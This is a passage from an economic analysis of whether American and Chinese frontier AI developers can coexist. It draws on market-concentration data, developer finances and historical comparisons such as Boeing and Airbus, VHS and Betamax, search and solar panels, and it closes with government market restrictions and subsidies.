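A simple version of his theory adds quality to the quantity model. Customers choose whichever product gives them the most quality for their money, and the fixed cost is proportional to quality raised to some power b. Each company improves its product until another dollar spent on quality would bring in less than a dollar. If companies also enter until they break even, their number satisfies

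n + 1/n − 2 = b/2

The size of the market, S, has dropped out of the equation. Only the cost of improving quality matters:

| Cost of doubling quality | Developers that break even |
|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 2 |
| 6 times as much | 3 |
| 23 times as much | 4 |
| 84 times as much | 5 |

In Sutton's theory, the cheaper it is to improve quality, the more companies spend to outdo each other and the fewer can afford to stay. Goldstein and Salib's claim about compute fits this theory well, though they don't use it. If doubling quality takes 100 times as much spending, the market supports about five developers.

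Five developers is a very rough estimate. A model that scores only slightly better on tests may be able to do twice as much of a customer's work. If so, quality in Sutton's sense would be much cheaper to improve, and the market would support fewer developers. Automated research could have the same effect if it made improvements cheaper.

The theory shows that Goldstein and Salib's comparison of training costs with revenue could go out of date quickly. Training costs may look small relative to the market today, but companies can keep raising them until they are large. By Goldstein and Salib's figures, the cost of training OpenAI's best model rose from about $100 million for GPT-4 to perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5.

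In the same model, a follower can make more profit than the leader. Suppose there are only two developers and S = 100. The leader has a fixed cost of 25, and the follower has a model 90% as good for half the fixed cost. After running costs, the leader keeps 27.7 and the follower 22.4. After fixed costs, the leader's profit is 2.7 and the follower's is 9.9. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate how a company like Moonshot could survive without ever leading. The leader would also have a reason to spend less on research, which would leave the follower less to copy.

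### Twenty developers or two countries

Counts of models released suggest that the industry has plenty of developers. Akimitsu calculated a Herfindahl index, the sum of squared market shares, of around 490 for frontier developers in 2025, equivalent to about 20 companies with equal shares. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. But when Akimitsu grouped the developers by nationality, the index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares.

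The two results are compatible because grouping companies adds their shares before squaring them. If 20 developers each have 5% of the market, the index by company is 20 × 5² = 500. If ten of them are American and ten Chinese, each country has 50%, and the index by country is 50² + 50² = 5,000, even though competition among the companies is unchanged.

The comparison also mixes two years. In 2025, Chinese developers released 79 of the 164 models in Akimitsu's sample and American developers released 68, which gives a national index of just over 4,000. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models released through July and matches a split of 16, six and one among three countries. Moving two models from the first country to the second would lower the index to 4,934. The apparent jump since 2025 could easily disappear by the end of the year.

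An equal split between two countries gives a national index of exactly 5,000, so a value above 5,000 is not alarming in itself. Displacement would push the index toward its maximum of 10,000.

These indices also count every model equally, whether or not anyone pays for it. Akimitsu's index based on OpenRouter usage was 1,149 in July 2026, equivalent to about nine companies. But even that index measures tokens rather than revenue. Many of the 20 or so developers behind the lower figure may earn little from their models.

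### Who pays for frontier research now

Anthropic comes closest to covering its costs with revenue. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its operating loss was $567 million, so revenue covered about 97% of its operating costs. It had made an operating profit the quarter before, and it blamed the swing to a loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for compute. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes.

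The company has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. Revenue grew by 47% in that quarter, and four quarters of growth at that rate would more than quadruple it. The commitments make sense if growth continues at roughly that rate, but they could ruin the company if revenue stalls. Much of the compute will serve paying customers, so not all of the sum is a fixed cost in the sense of the model above. But the company must pay for the capacity it has promised to buy even if demand falls short.

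OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025, according to Goldstein and Salib, and a report they cite put its annualized revenue above $25 billion by March 2026. A 2024 report they also cite projected that OpenAI would lose $5 billion that year. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. OpenAI is therefore counting on the market to become several times larger. That growth would let the market support more developers in the simple quantity model, but in Sutton's model it would mostly pay for larger research budgets.

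Falling prices make the bet riskier. *A Change in AI Strategy*, by the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), reports that OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80% to win customers. Tunguz also found that prices had fallen by 41% while the number of tokens rose by 50%. If both figures describe the same market over the same period, total spending fell by about 11%. He concludes that models may have become commodities and that their developers may be like airlines, with high costs and low margins. Anthropic's third-quarter growth suggests that this hasn't yet happened to every developer.

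Chinese developers are much smaller than the leading American ones. Moonshot reported $1 billion in annualized revenue for August, about one-seventieth of Anthropic's pace in the same quarter. MiniMax and Zhipu disclosed their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax had revenue of about $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and lost $512 million, though much of that loss was an accounting charge. Zhipu had revenue of about 191 million yuan ($27 million) in the first half of 2025 and spent roughly eight times as much on research and development. Sales plainly did not cover the cost of developing these companies' models. But the MiniMax and Zhipu figures are more than a year old, and Moonshot's sales, at least, have grown fast since then.

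Moonshot has stayed about three months behind with a tiny fraction of Anthropic's revenue, which strongly supports Goldstein and Salib's claim that following is much cheaper than leading. Following may still be unprofitable, because investors may be covering Moonshot's losses. DeepSeek's founder has said that its prices more than cover the cost of its equipment, but that claim is about running models, not developing them.

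Alibaba and ByteDance, like Google, Amazon and Meta, can pay for research with money from their other businesses. The number of developers therefore need not depend on revenue from models. Alibaba, for example, might accept a loss on Qwen if Qwen brought customers to its cloud. These companies could keep a frontier developer in each country even if no independent laboratory made a profit.

### Four possible markets

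Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, asks how interchangeable models will become and how much money it will take to build a competitive one. The answers produce four scenarios:

| | Little capital needed | A great deal of capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable models | **Generic AI**: many companies catch up with the frontier, and models become like drugs after their patents expire | **Brent Crude AI**: tokens are as interchangeable as oil, but only very large companies can afford to produce them |
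| Distinct models | **Specialized Frontiers**: different companies lead in different fields, thanks to their own data and knowledge of an industry | **Big AI**: each generation needs more compute, data and money than the last, and a few giants share the profits |

Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla who wrote the paper in a personal capacity, focuses mainly on what Europe should do. But the scenarios also help show when a country could permanently lose its frontier developers.

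A country is very unlikely to lose its AI developers permanently if building a model takes little capital. In the Generic AI scenario, a new Chinese developer could start cheaply even if every existing one closed. American laboratories might lose most of their value, but the United States could still build another model. The market would also support many companies in the Specialized Frontiers scenario, although a country might lead in medicine or manufacturing without having a leading general-purpose model.

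Displacement becomes a danger when building a model is very expensive. In Big AI, a Chinese company without enough chips or foreign customers could fall behind and never raise enough money to catch up. In Brent Crude AI, either country's developers could displace the other's. Companies with huge fixed costs would sell interchangeable products, as in the price war described earlier, and those with the cheapest compute or the most patient owners would last longest.

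The present market doesn't fit any one scenario exactly. The best closed models still sell for much more than open ones, and the leaders' commitments suggest that they expect the Big AI scenario. But Moonshot's small revenue suggests that a company can get close to the frontier with far less revenue than the leaders have. Gahntz argues that only Big AI would justify the leading laboratories' current valuations. If investors decided that another scenario was more likely, research funding could quickly run out.

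Chip and compute suppliers do well in all four scenarios. That favors the United States as long as China is short of advanced chips, but not necessarily independent American laboratories, which have to buy their compute.

### What a bust would do

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a collapse like those in the railroad industry could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. In the 1890s, railroads with about a quarter of American track went bankrupt, and bankers merged many of them into larger systems.

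Something similar could happen in AI because independent laboratories have promised to buy compute years in advance. If revenue fell or investors stopped lending, they would still owe the money and might have to sell themselves to a creditor or supplier. The likely buyers are companies with large profits from other businesses. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that such companies can absorb short-term losses and come out ahead in the long run. They also own much of the compute the laboratories rent. Three companies control two-thirds of American cloud compute, by Wheeler's count in Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists*.

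A bust can also help new companies by leaving cheap equipment behind. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that this is unlikely to happen on the same scale in AI, because the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier booms are missing. Today's infrastructure owners are better placed to keep the profits, either by charging developers high prices or by buying failed companies. AI chips also go out of date within a few years, while a railroad embankment can last for a century. It suggests that open-weight models could act as a counterweight, since anyone could keep building on them after a crash. A new developer could then avoid starting from nothing, but would still need money to reach the frontier.

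Wheeler's argument is about the number of companies, and a bust could reduce that number sharply without displacing either country. Google and Amazon might absorb or outlast the independent American laboratories, and Alibaba and ByteDance might do the same in China. Each country would then depend on a few companies for which frontier models are a sideline. The greater danger is that the survivors would decide frontier research had been a mistake. With fewer competitors, they could keep selling their existing models for years without having to pay for better ones. If that happened in only one country, the other could pull more than a year ahead.

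## What other two-firm markets show

People who expect coexistence often point to an industry where two rivals have lasted for decades. *The war between competing AI models* (Ma, 2026) reported one such forecast, made in July 2026 by Deutsche Bank analyst Adrian Cox. Cox considered VHS and Betamax, two incompatible home videocassette formats, of which only VHS survived. He thought AI would probably turn out more like smartphones, which run either Apple's tightly controlled premium system or Google's larger and more customizable Android. He expects open models to hold down the prices of closed ones, while closed models keep setting the standard for quality and safety. Jensen Huang agreed that the world needs both, though his company, Nvidia, sells chips to developers of both.

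Cox was comparing open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. If Amazon's Ergo became the Android of AI and Claude became its iPhone, Cox would be right, even though there might be no Chinese frontier developer left. Sorted by country, the smartphone market is closer to displacement, because Apple and Google are both American and the systems they replaced included those of Nokia in Finland and BlackBerry in Canada.

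Part of the smartphone analogy still holds. A cheap, widely used product and an expensive, more profitable one can share a market for a long time, and Chinese and American models divide OpenRouter's business in roughly this way today. But the smartphone market gives no reason to expect that the cheaper models will keep coming from China.

### Boeing and Airbus

Aircraft are a better comparison because the two companies come from different places and their governments care which one wins. By the early 1970s three American companies, Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed, dominated the market for large jets. European aerospace companies founded Airbus in 1970 with their governments' backing, and American manufacturers gave it as little chance as they had given Concorde. *How Much Does Airbus’s Rise Over 1974-1989 Owe to “Political Sales”?* covers all 2,215 wide-body jets (those with two aisles)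 that the four companies delivered from 1969 to 1989:

| Company | Wide-body deliveries, 1969–1989 | Share | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | 1,036 | 47% | Still in business |
| Airbus (from 1974) | 484 | 22% | Still in business |
| McDonnell Douglas | 446 | 20% | Merged with Boeing in 1997 |
| Lockheed | 249 | 11% | Delivered its last in 1985 |

Airbus's 22% is an average over a period when it was growing fast. By the end of the 1980s it had about 38% of the wide-body market.

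In 2025 Airbus delivered 793 aircraft and Boeing delivered 600, a split of 57% to 43% (Airbus 2026; Boeing 2026). But Boeing won 57% of the two companies' net orders, with 1,173 to Airbus's 889 (The National 2026). The industry's economics have traditionally left room for only two viable producers in the world, according to *Lina Khan's Defective Critique of Boeing as National Champion* (2024), a reply by the think tank ITIF to a critic of Boeing's 1997 merger.

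Airbus and Boeing have both lasted partly because neither can build enough aircraft to replace the other. Boeing delivered 806 aircraft in 2018. After two fatal crashes of its 737 Max, in October 2018 and March 2019, a worldwide grounding and a pandemic, it did not deliver 600 in a year again until 2025. Yet an airline that wanted to switch to Airbus still faced a long wait. Airbus ended 2025 with 8,754 unfilled orders, or 11 years of work at that year's pace. Airbus also finds it hard to speed up. It needed a record 160 deliveries in December 2026 to reach its target of 870 for the year, according to Reuters' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026).

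The shortage of compute protects weaker AI developers in a similar way, since a leader without spare chips has to leave some customers to its competitors. This protection is less reliable than in aircraft, because a data center that runs Kimi could switch to another company's model, while Airbus can't build its jets in Boeing's factories.

China has been trying to join this duopoly since 2008, when it set up the state-owned manufacturer COMAC. COMAC's C919, a competitor to the 737, carried its first paying passengers in 2023. It still uses engines from a US-French joint venture, and the US government stopped their export for several weeks in 2025. COMAC used fifteen years of state money and a huge home market to enter the business, but it isn't yet a serious rival. Chinese AI developers have come much closer to the leaders in much less time.

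### How a subsidy can decide who enters

Aircraft are also the standard example in the economics of subsidies. In the early 1980s, James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed that a government could sometimes make its country richer by helping one of its companies take profits from a foreign rival. *Is Free Trade Passé?* (Krugman 1987) reduced their argument to a small table.

Boeing and Airbus can each produce a new 150-seat aircraft or stay out. Krugman assumes that they sell only to other countries, so that a company's profit is the same as its country's gain. The market is big enough for one company but not for two. The numbers are profits beyond a normal return on capital, and he made them up:

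| | Airbus produces | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing produces** | Boeing −5, Airbus −5 | Boeing 100, Airbus 0 |
| **Boeing stays out** | Boeing 0, Airbus 100 | Boeing 0, Airbus 0 |

Each company wants to produce only if the other doesn't. Krugman gives Boeing a head start, so it commits to producing first. Airbus would then lose 5 by producing and earn nothing by staying out, so it stays out and Boeing earns 100.

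Now suppose that European governments promise Airbus 10 if it produces, whatever Boeing does, and that they do so before Boeing has committed itself:

| | Airbus produces | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing produces** | Boeing −5, Airbus 5 | Boeing 100, Airbus 0 |
| **Boeing stays out** | Boeing 0, Airbus 110 | Boeing 0, Airbus 0 |

Airbus now makes money whether or not Boeing produces, so it will certainly produce. Boeing knows this and would lose 5 if it produced too, so it stays out, and Airbus earns 110. European taxpayers paid 10 of that, and the other 100 is what Boeing would have earned. A fairly small subsidy has moved the whole industry from North America to Europe.

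In reality both companies survived. Krugman was illustrating an idea, not making a forecast, and he explained why governments shouldn't rely on it. They don't know the numbers in the table, they can't be sure how companies will respond, new competitors may take the profits, and other governments may retaliate. But the reason the outcome was so different still matters, because the same table could be drawn for Anthropic and Moonshot.

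Part of the answer is that Krugman's example lets each company choose only whether to produce. In Brander and Spencer's own models, companies choose how much to produce or how much research to do, and a subsidy usually shrinks the rival without driving it out of the market. Suppose the price of an aircraft is 100 minus the total number sold, and each one costs 10 to build. Without subsidies, each company sells 30 and earns 900 before fixed costs. If Europe pays Airbus 9 per aircraft, Airbus sells 36 and Boeing sells 27. Europe gains 72 after paying for the subsidy. Boeing's profit before fixed costs falls to 729, so it would leave only if its fixed costs were higher than that.

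Governments on both sides also subsidized their aircraft makers. Macmillan's *High-Technology Export Subsidies*, a textbook treatment of the same game, begins with the United States subsidizing Boeing and Europe subsidizing Airbus. Airbus's governments gave it cheap loans and more direct help. Gernot Klepper, an economist at the Kiel Institute, described a German guarantee against a weak dollar that would pay the German part of Airbus some 240 million marks in 1990. Europeans replied that American manufacturers were subsidized through military contracts, and Boeing's 747 did grow partly out of a losing bid to build a military transport. The World Trade Organization eventually ruled against both sides.

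If the United States also pays Boeing 10 in Krugman's table, each company earns 5 when both produce, and neither wants to leave. But each government spends 10 for its company to earn 5, so either country would be better off by 5 if it stopped paying and let its company close. The governments kept paying for decades, so they presumably wanted something besides profit, such as jobs, military suppliers or independence from a foreign monopoly. Any government that values having its own manufacturer at more than 5 will keep paying.

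The most useful lesson for AI is probably that subsidies alone can't displace a rival whose government is willing to lose money on it indefinitely. The US and Chinese governments may both be willing to do that for their AI developers, because both treat frontier models as a matter of national security. Taxpayers in both countries would be poorer as a result.

Sunk costs explain some of the rest. The companies in Krugman's example decide before they have spent anything, whereas Boeing had already paid to develop its aircraft when Airbus arrived. Suppose the loss of 5 includes 20 that Boeing has already spent. Boeing would lose 5 in total by staying and 20 by leaving, so it stays. A company in this position usually leaves only when it has to pay for a new generation of products.

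An aircraft maker can sell a design for decades before it has to pay for a new one. Of the 600 jets Boeing delivered in 2025, 447 were 737s, a much-updated design that entered service in 1968. An AI developer has to pay for a new generation several times a year. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and had replaced it by October. Money already spent therefore protects a struggling AI developer only for months.

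The American side also began with three companies. Airbus took business that an American company might have had, but the two weaker American companies left the market and Boeing stayed. A subsidized Chinese developer could likewise bankrupt an American one without coming close to displacing American developers as a group.

Finally, Airbus sold something nobody else offered. Its A300 was a twin-engine wide-body for short and medium routes, and it used less fuel at a time of two oil crises. *How Much Does Airbus's Rise Owe* also found that politics helped to divide the customers. Government-owned airlines and those whose countries traded heavily with Airbus's home countries were more likely to buy Airbus wide-bodies, while private airlines and those whose countries traded heavily with the United States were more likely to buy American ones. These comparisons cover one factor at a time, so they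 can't prove that any particular sale was political. But if AI customers were similarly divided by alliance and trade, it would help both countries' developers last.

### Apple and Android

Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, and the first Android phone followed in 2008, after other companies had started the smartphone market. In 2009, Nokia's Symbian system still ran nearly half of the smartphones sold worldwide, and BlackBerry's ran about a fifth. Microsoft paid more than $7 billion for Nokia's phone business in 2014, wrote off more than that the next year, and later gave up on phones. Android now runs a little over 70% of the world's smartphones and Apple's iOS runs nearly all the others, although iPhones are the majority in the United States.

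Apps are most of the reason the smartphone market has two main operating systems. People want a phone that has the apps they use, and programmers write apps for the phones that most people have. Two systems had enough users to justify that work, and Microsoft could not persuade enough programmers to support a third. Few people switch between the two because they would have to buy apps again and learn new habits.

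Governments have also struggled to disturb the duopoly. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, wrote in July that Google had just lost its last appeal against a €4.1 billion European fine over Android, and that by then it and Apple had mostly done what the European Union asked. He thought the fine and the companies' compliance had made no difference to competition.

Apple's app store takes in about twice as much from app buyers as Google's, even though Android has many more users. Google can accept this because it gives Android away to bring people to its search engine and advertisements. Alibaba's open models could similarly bring customers to its cloud business, but Moonshot has no comparable business.

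In 2019, after Android and iOS had settled into a duopoly, the US government cut Huawei off from much American technology, including Google's version of Android, and Huawei built its own system, HarmonyOS. By Counterpoint Research's count, HarmonyOS passed iOS in sales within China in early 2024, when each had roughly a sixth of the market. Microsoft had failed to establish a third system despite its wealth. Huawei succeeded because the sanctions left it no alternative and because it had tens of millions of loyal customers in a country where Google's app store doesn't operate anyway. HarmonyOS is still rare outside China. If this case is a guide, cutting Chinese companies off from American AI would be more likely to produce a separate Chinese industry than to leave China without one.

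### VHS and Betamax

Sony launched the Betamax videocassette format in 1975, and its smaller Japanese rival JVC launched VHS, which eventually won, in 1976. Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics*, found that neither format kept an advantage in features, price or quality for long, and that the usual story of a worse product winning is at best half true. Betamax pictures may have been slightly better, but both formats descended from the same Sony machine.

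| Year | Betamax recorders made | VHS recorders made | Betamax share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 175,000 | 110,000 | 61% |
| 1978 | 594,000 | 878,000 | 40% |
| 1980 | 1.5 million | 2.9 million | 34% |
| 1984 | 6 million | 23.5 million | 20% |
| 1988 | 148,000 | 44.8 million | 0.3% |

JVC got ahead by finding allies. It let other companies help improve VHS and supplied them with finished machines to sell under their own names. Sony refused to do that, and in 1975 it turned down Hitachi's request for a license. JVC's parent company, Matsushita, then built more production capacity than all other Japanese manufacturers combined. When the American company RCA asked for a recorder that could hold a whole football game, Matsushita assigned 70 engineers, who doubled the playing time to four hours in two months.

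Film rentals ended the contest between VHS and Betamax. In the late 1970s, three-quarters of American VCR owners bought no recorded tapes, so the format hardly mattered to them. In the mid-1980s, rental shops became widespread and stocked the format most customers had. This gave new buyers a reason to choose VHS, which gave shops a reason to stock even more of it. Cusumano and colleagues think VHS would probably have won anyway, but rentals ended any chance of Betamax surviving as a second format.

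Betamax production grew tenfold between 1978 and 1984 while its market share halved, and then production collapsed. That may be a warning for American AI companies that have lost most of OpenRouter's traffic but are selling more than ever. The resemblance is only partial, because these companies still earn most of the revenue and AI has no equivalent of the video rental shop, which favored the more popular format.

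The winner of a format war may also earn little from it. JVC's VHS won, and Sony began making VHS recorders itself in 1988, but JVC had shared the technology so freely that it earned little on its investment, according to NYU Stern's teaching case. Moonshot takes the same risk when it publishes its weights.

JVC's VHS and Sony's Betamax were both Japanese, so the contest between them did not decide which country led. Japanese companies had already displaced American ones. Ampex, a small California company, invented the video recorder in 1956 and had made about 75% of those in use in 1962. Its machines cost over $50,000 and went to television stations. Japanese companies studied them, found ways around Ampex's patents and spent almost two decades making recorders smaller and cheaper. By the time the home market opened, neither Ampex nor RCA could mass-produce a recorder that households would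 buy. RCA dropped its own design after seeing the Betamax and sold Matsushita's machines instead. Philips, the main European manufacturer, competed for about a decade with its own format, which was too expensive.

This looks closer to the case for Chinese displacement than anything in the format war does. American companies led in an expensive technology for professionals, and foreign companies made it cheap enough for everybody. Before the American companies lost their professional customers, they lost the much larger market that came later, and with it their reason to stay in the business. AI developers would make a similar mistake if they left cheap models to others, but Google and Amazon, at least, are not doing that.

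### Google and Baidu

Search is the clearest example of each country having its own winner. Google opened a censored Chinese version of its search engine in 2006. Baidu, a Beijing company founded in 2000, was already ahead, but Google was gaining. At the end of 2009 Baidu had about 58% of Chinese search revenue and Google about 36%, according to the research firm Analysys.

In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its systems and that it would stop censoring its search results in China. In March it began sending Chinese users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong, which the authorities could slow down or block. Within a year its share of the Chinese search market had fallen below 20%. China has blocked nearly all of Google's services since 2014. Outside China, Google handles about nine searches in ten.

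In search, the United States and China have coexisted, each with a leading company. Search has very high fixed costs and users can switch engines instantly, which might have been expected to leave one winner worldwide. Whatever its motives, the Chinese government kept the Chinese company in business by removing Google from its market. That may not have been necessary, because Yandex in Russia and Naver in South Korea competed successfully with Google in countries where it could operate.

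Protection at home did not make Baidu strong abroad. Baidu opened a Japanese search engine in 2008 and closed it in 2015. Krugman notes that a protected home market can, under some conditions, help a company export, because it raises the company's profits and lowers those of its foreign rival, which may then stay out of the business. But Google stayed in search after losing China, and a search engine tuned to Chinese websites and censorship probably had little to offer users elsewhere. By contrast, the Chinese AI developers Moonshot and MiniMax already earn most of their revenue abroad, so they have more to lose than Baidu did if foreign governments close their markets.

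### Solar panels

The strongest precedent for displacement is in solar power. In 2005 Japan made almost half of the world's solar cells, Europe about a quarter and China less than a tenth. Solyndra, an American startup with a $535 million federal loan guarantee, went bankrupt in 2011. Q-Cells, a German company that was the world's largest cell manufacturer in 2008, filed for insolvency in 2012, and a South Korean company bought it. SolarWorld, the last big German manufacturer, became insolvent in 2017 and again in 2018. By 2022 China had more than 80% of the world's capacity at every stage of production, according to the International Energy Agency.

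Chinese manufacturers had cheap loans, cheap land and substantial help from local governments. The International Energy Agency found that China had invested more than $50 billion in new solar factories since 2011, ten times as much as Europe. Western governments also spent heavily on solar power, but mainly by guaranteeing a good price to anyone who produced solar electricity. A German household got the same payment wherever its panels were made, and Chinese panels were cheaper. Through these payments, German electricity customers helped fund the Chinese manufacturers whose competition drove German manufacturers into bankruptcy.

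This was easy partly because customers buy a panel once and almost none of them care about the brand. Chinese companies could also buy the know-how by buying complete production lines from Western equipment manufacturers. By the time the United States imposed tariffs in 2012 and the European Union set minimum prices in 2013, Chinese factories were already much larger and cheaper.

Many of the Chinese companies failed too. Suntech, which had been the world's largest maker of panels, put its main subsidiary into bankruptcy in 2013. China still won the market because other companies took over the factories and customers. One large American manufacturer, First Solar, survived. It uses a technology that doesn't depend on Chinese silicon, and tariffs and tax credits have helped it. Both cases suggest that displacement is less complete when a company makes a product that differs from everyone else's.

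### How AI compares

Five features do most of the work in these histories:

| Market | Fixed costs | Switching costs | Benefits from other users | State support | Closed home markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Very high, every few decades | High | Small | Heavy on both sides | Partly |
| Smartphone systems | High | Moderate | Large (apps) | Little | Google's services in China |
| Home video | Moderate | High | Large (rental tapes) | Little | No |
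| Search | High | Very low | Moderate | Mostly through blocking | China |
| Solar panels | Moderate | None | None | Heavy, mainly in China | Tariffs, but late |
| AI models | Very high, every few months | Low, perhaps rising | Small so far | Growing on both sides | Partly |

Few companies survive in aircraft, phones and search because fixed costs are high. AI developers also have high fixed costs and, as in Sutton's theory, can choose to raise them as the market grows. But fixed costs only limit the number of companies, and in those three markets they did not determine whether the survivors were in one country or two.

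Switching costs tend to preserve existing market shares. An airline trains its pilots and mechanics on one family of aircraft and stocks spare parts for it, so it rarely changes supplier over a small difference in price. Changing AI models is usually far easier. This makes every developer's position less secure, but it also lets one that has fallen behind win customers back with its next release. Companies that have built agents around one model may find it harder to switch.

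A market is most likely to produce a single winner when its product becomes more useful as more people use it. This effect drove Betamax out of the market and kept Microsoft out of phones, but it is weak in AI. Evans observed in July 2026 that Anthropic had led for a couple of weeks before OpenAI caught up, and that nobody in the leading group had a lasting advantage or a clear way to get one. If agents from different companies had to work with each other, or if most business software came to support only one developer's agents, the AI market would start to resemble the phone market.

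The aircraft and solar cases differ in whom governments paid. Europe and the United States each paid to keep an aircraft manufacturer, and each still has one. In solar, China paid manufacturers while Europe mostly paid customers, and Europe lost its manufacturers. The comparison suggests that a government could spend heavily on getting its schools and hospitals to use AI and still lose its developers if the schools and hospitals bought foreign models.

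A closed home market saved the second company in search and helped create a third system in phones. Existing barriers to foreign AI models are patchier than China's barrier to Google, but distrust can have a similar effect without a formal ban. After the US government restricted access to Anthropic's best models, Evans pointed out that companies outside the United States now had to consider that they could lose a basic technology at any time. Airlines like having two manufacturers partly so that neither can dictate terms, and buyers in India or Brazil may come to want both American and Chinese models for the same reason.

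AI looks most like aircraft in its costs and politics, which favors coexistence. It looks more like solar panels or search in how easily customers can leave, which is a reason to doubt coexistence, mainly if models become as interchangeable as panels and only one government is willing to pay for losses. Five famous cases are far too few to estimate odds from, especially since people are more likely to remember the duopolies that lasted.

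### Where every comparison fails

An AI model may help design its successor, which a Boeing 737 cannot do. If recursive self-improvement becomes strong enough, a lead in AI could help produce a larger one in a way that no lead in aircraft, phones or search ever did. Solar panels come closest. Their price has fallen by about a fifth each time the world's cumulative production has doubled, so large manufacturers gained experience that lowered their costs further. But each further fall required doubling everything made until then, and much of the improvement came from machines that competitors could also buy, whereas an AI laboratory can keep its automated researchers to itself.

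The other difference helps the follower. An AI developer can distill a rival's model by training its own on that model's answers, which gives it some of the ability without repeating all of the research. By contrast, Airbus's engineers could have bought a 747 and measured every part, but they would still have needed factories, suppliers, test flights and years of work before they could sell a copy. JVC could learn a lot from Sony's machines, but it still had to design a recorder and find somebody to mass-produce it.

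These differences have opposite effects, and no earlier industry had either, so none can show which effect is stronger. Both also speed up change. Airbus took about 15 years to get from its first delivery to 38% of the wide-body market, which gave its governments time to argue, pay, and correct their mistakes. Europe had less time in solar, where Q-Cells went from first in the world to insolvency in four years. A government that waited until its last frontier AI developer was in trouble might have only a few model generations, perhaps a year, to decide whether it wanted a state-backed competitor like Airbus.

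## How governments keep rival developers alive or shut them out

Governments can help a developer before it starts to fail. China and the United States already close parts of their markets to each other's AI models and spend public money on the industry. Most of the market restrictions exist for censorship or security rather than to rescue developers, but they give each country's developers some customers that foreign competitors can't reach.

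### A Chinese market closed from both sides

Chinese regulators issued their Interim Measures for generative AI in July 2023. A company must file its service with the government if the service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, which covers any popular chatbot. Digital Policy Alert explains that an app that only calls a filed model through an API goes through a simpler registration with a local office. Both kinds of service must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

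At the end of February 2026, China's list of generative AI services had 796 filed services and 481 registered apps. By the end of October, it had 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). China Daily names DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot among the filed services. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not officially available in mainland China.

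Foreign brands can offer AI in China by working with a Chinese partner. Apple completed a filing for its Apple Intelligence features on iPads and laptops in November 2026, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). In February 2025, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said Apple would use his company's AI for iPhones sold in China. If that arrangement still holds, Apple's Chinese users will be using Alibaba's models, which protects a Chinese developer.

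The system slows Chinese developers too. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* puts the usual wait at two to five months, about as long as a frontier model stays current. Updated versions generally don't appear in the registry, so the wait probably hurts new companies more than established ones. The registry also doesn't cover overseas business, where Moonshot and MiniMax earn most of their money, or models that companies use only internally. The protection therefore matters most to companies with many Chinese consumers, such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

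American companies also refuse to serve the Chinese market. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies anywhere whose majority owners are in China or another restricted region, as Chhabra told the Senate. A Chinese-owned software company in Singapore, for example, can't legitimately buy Claude.

Anthropic refuses to sell Claude in China because it wants to protect American security, but this also gives Chinese developers customers who might have preferred Claude. Beijing has closed the market too, so Claude could be sold there only if Beijing approved it and Anthropic changed its policy.

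### American limits on Chinese models

US restrictions on Chinese models are much narrower. Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025, and other states soon did the same. Under federal guidance from April 2025, agencies should buy American AI where they can. The Department of Homeland Security's October 2026 order bars DeepSeek from federal civilian procurement. These rules protect American developers' sales to government, but private American companies can still use Chinese models, and many do.

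A general ban would matter far more, especially to MiniMax and Moonshot. If American allies joined it, either company might be unable to pay for its next model. Alibaba and ByteDance would lose much less. A ban could therefore bankrupt some of China's best-known developers and still leave the country with a frontier developer.

A ban would also hurt the American companies that host Chinese models. But the US government could justify one on security grounds. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" because hackers use them in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said the United States wanted to "de-risk" its economic relationship with China, not decouple from it.

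### Public money

Direct government spending is still small next to what the leading American developers earn. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic took in about $200 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. Contracts of this size may help a developer win other government customers, but they are too small to keep it at the frontier.

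In January 2025, China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), roughly eight times Moonshot's annualized revenue in August 2026. The fund invests across the whole industry, so model developers will get only part of it. But because following the leading developers costs less than leading, even a modest share could pay for several training runs at a company of Moonshot's size, while the same amount would hardly change anything at OpenAI.

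Beijing also uses procurement to support its chipmakers. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese chips. This protects Huawei but somewhat disadvantages AI developers, who often prefer Nvidia's chips.

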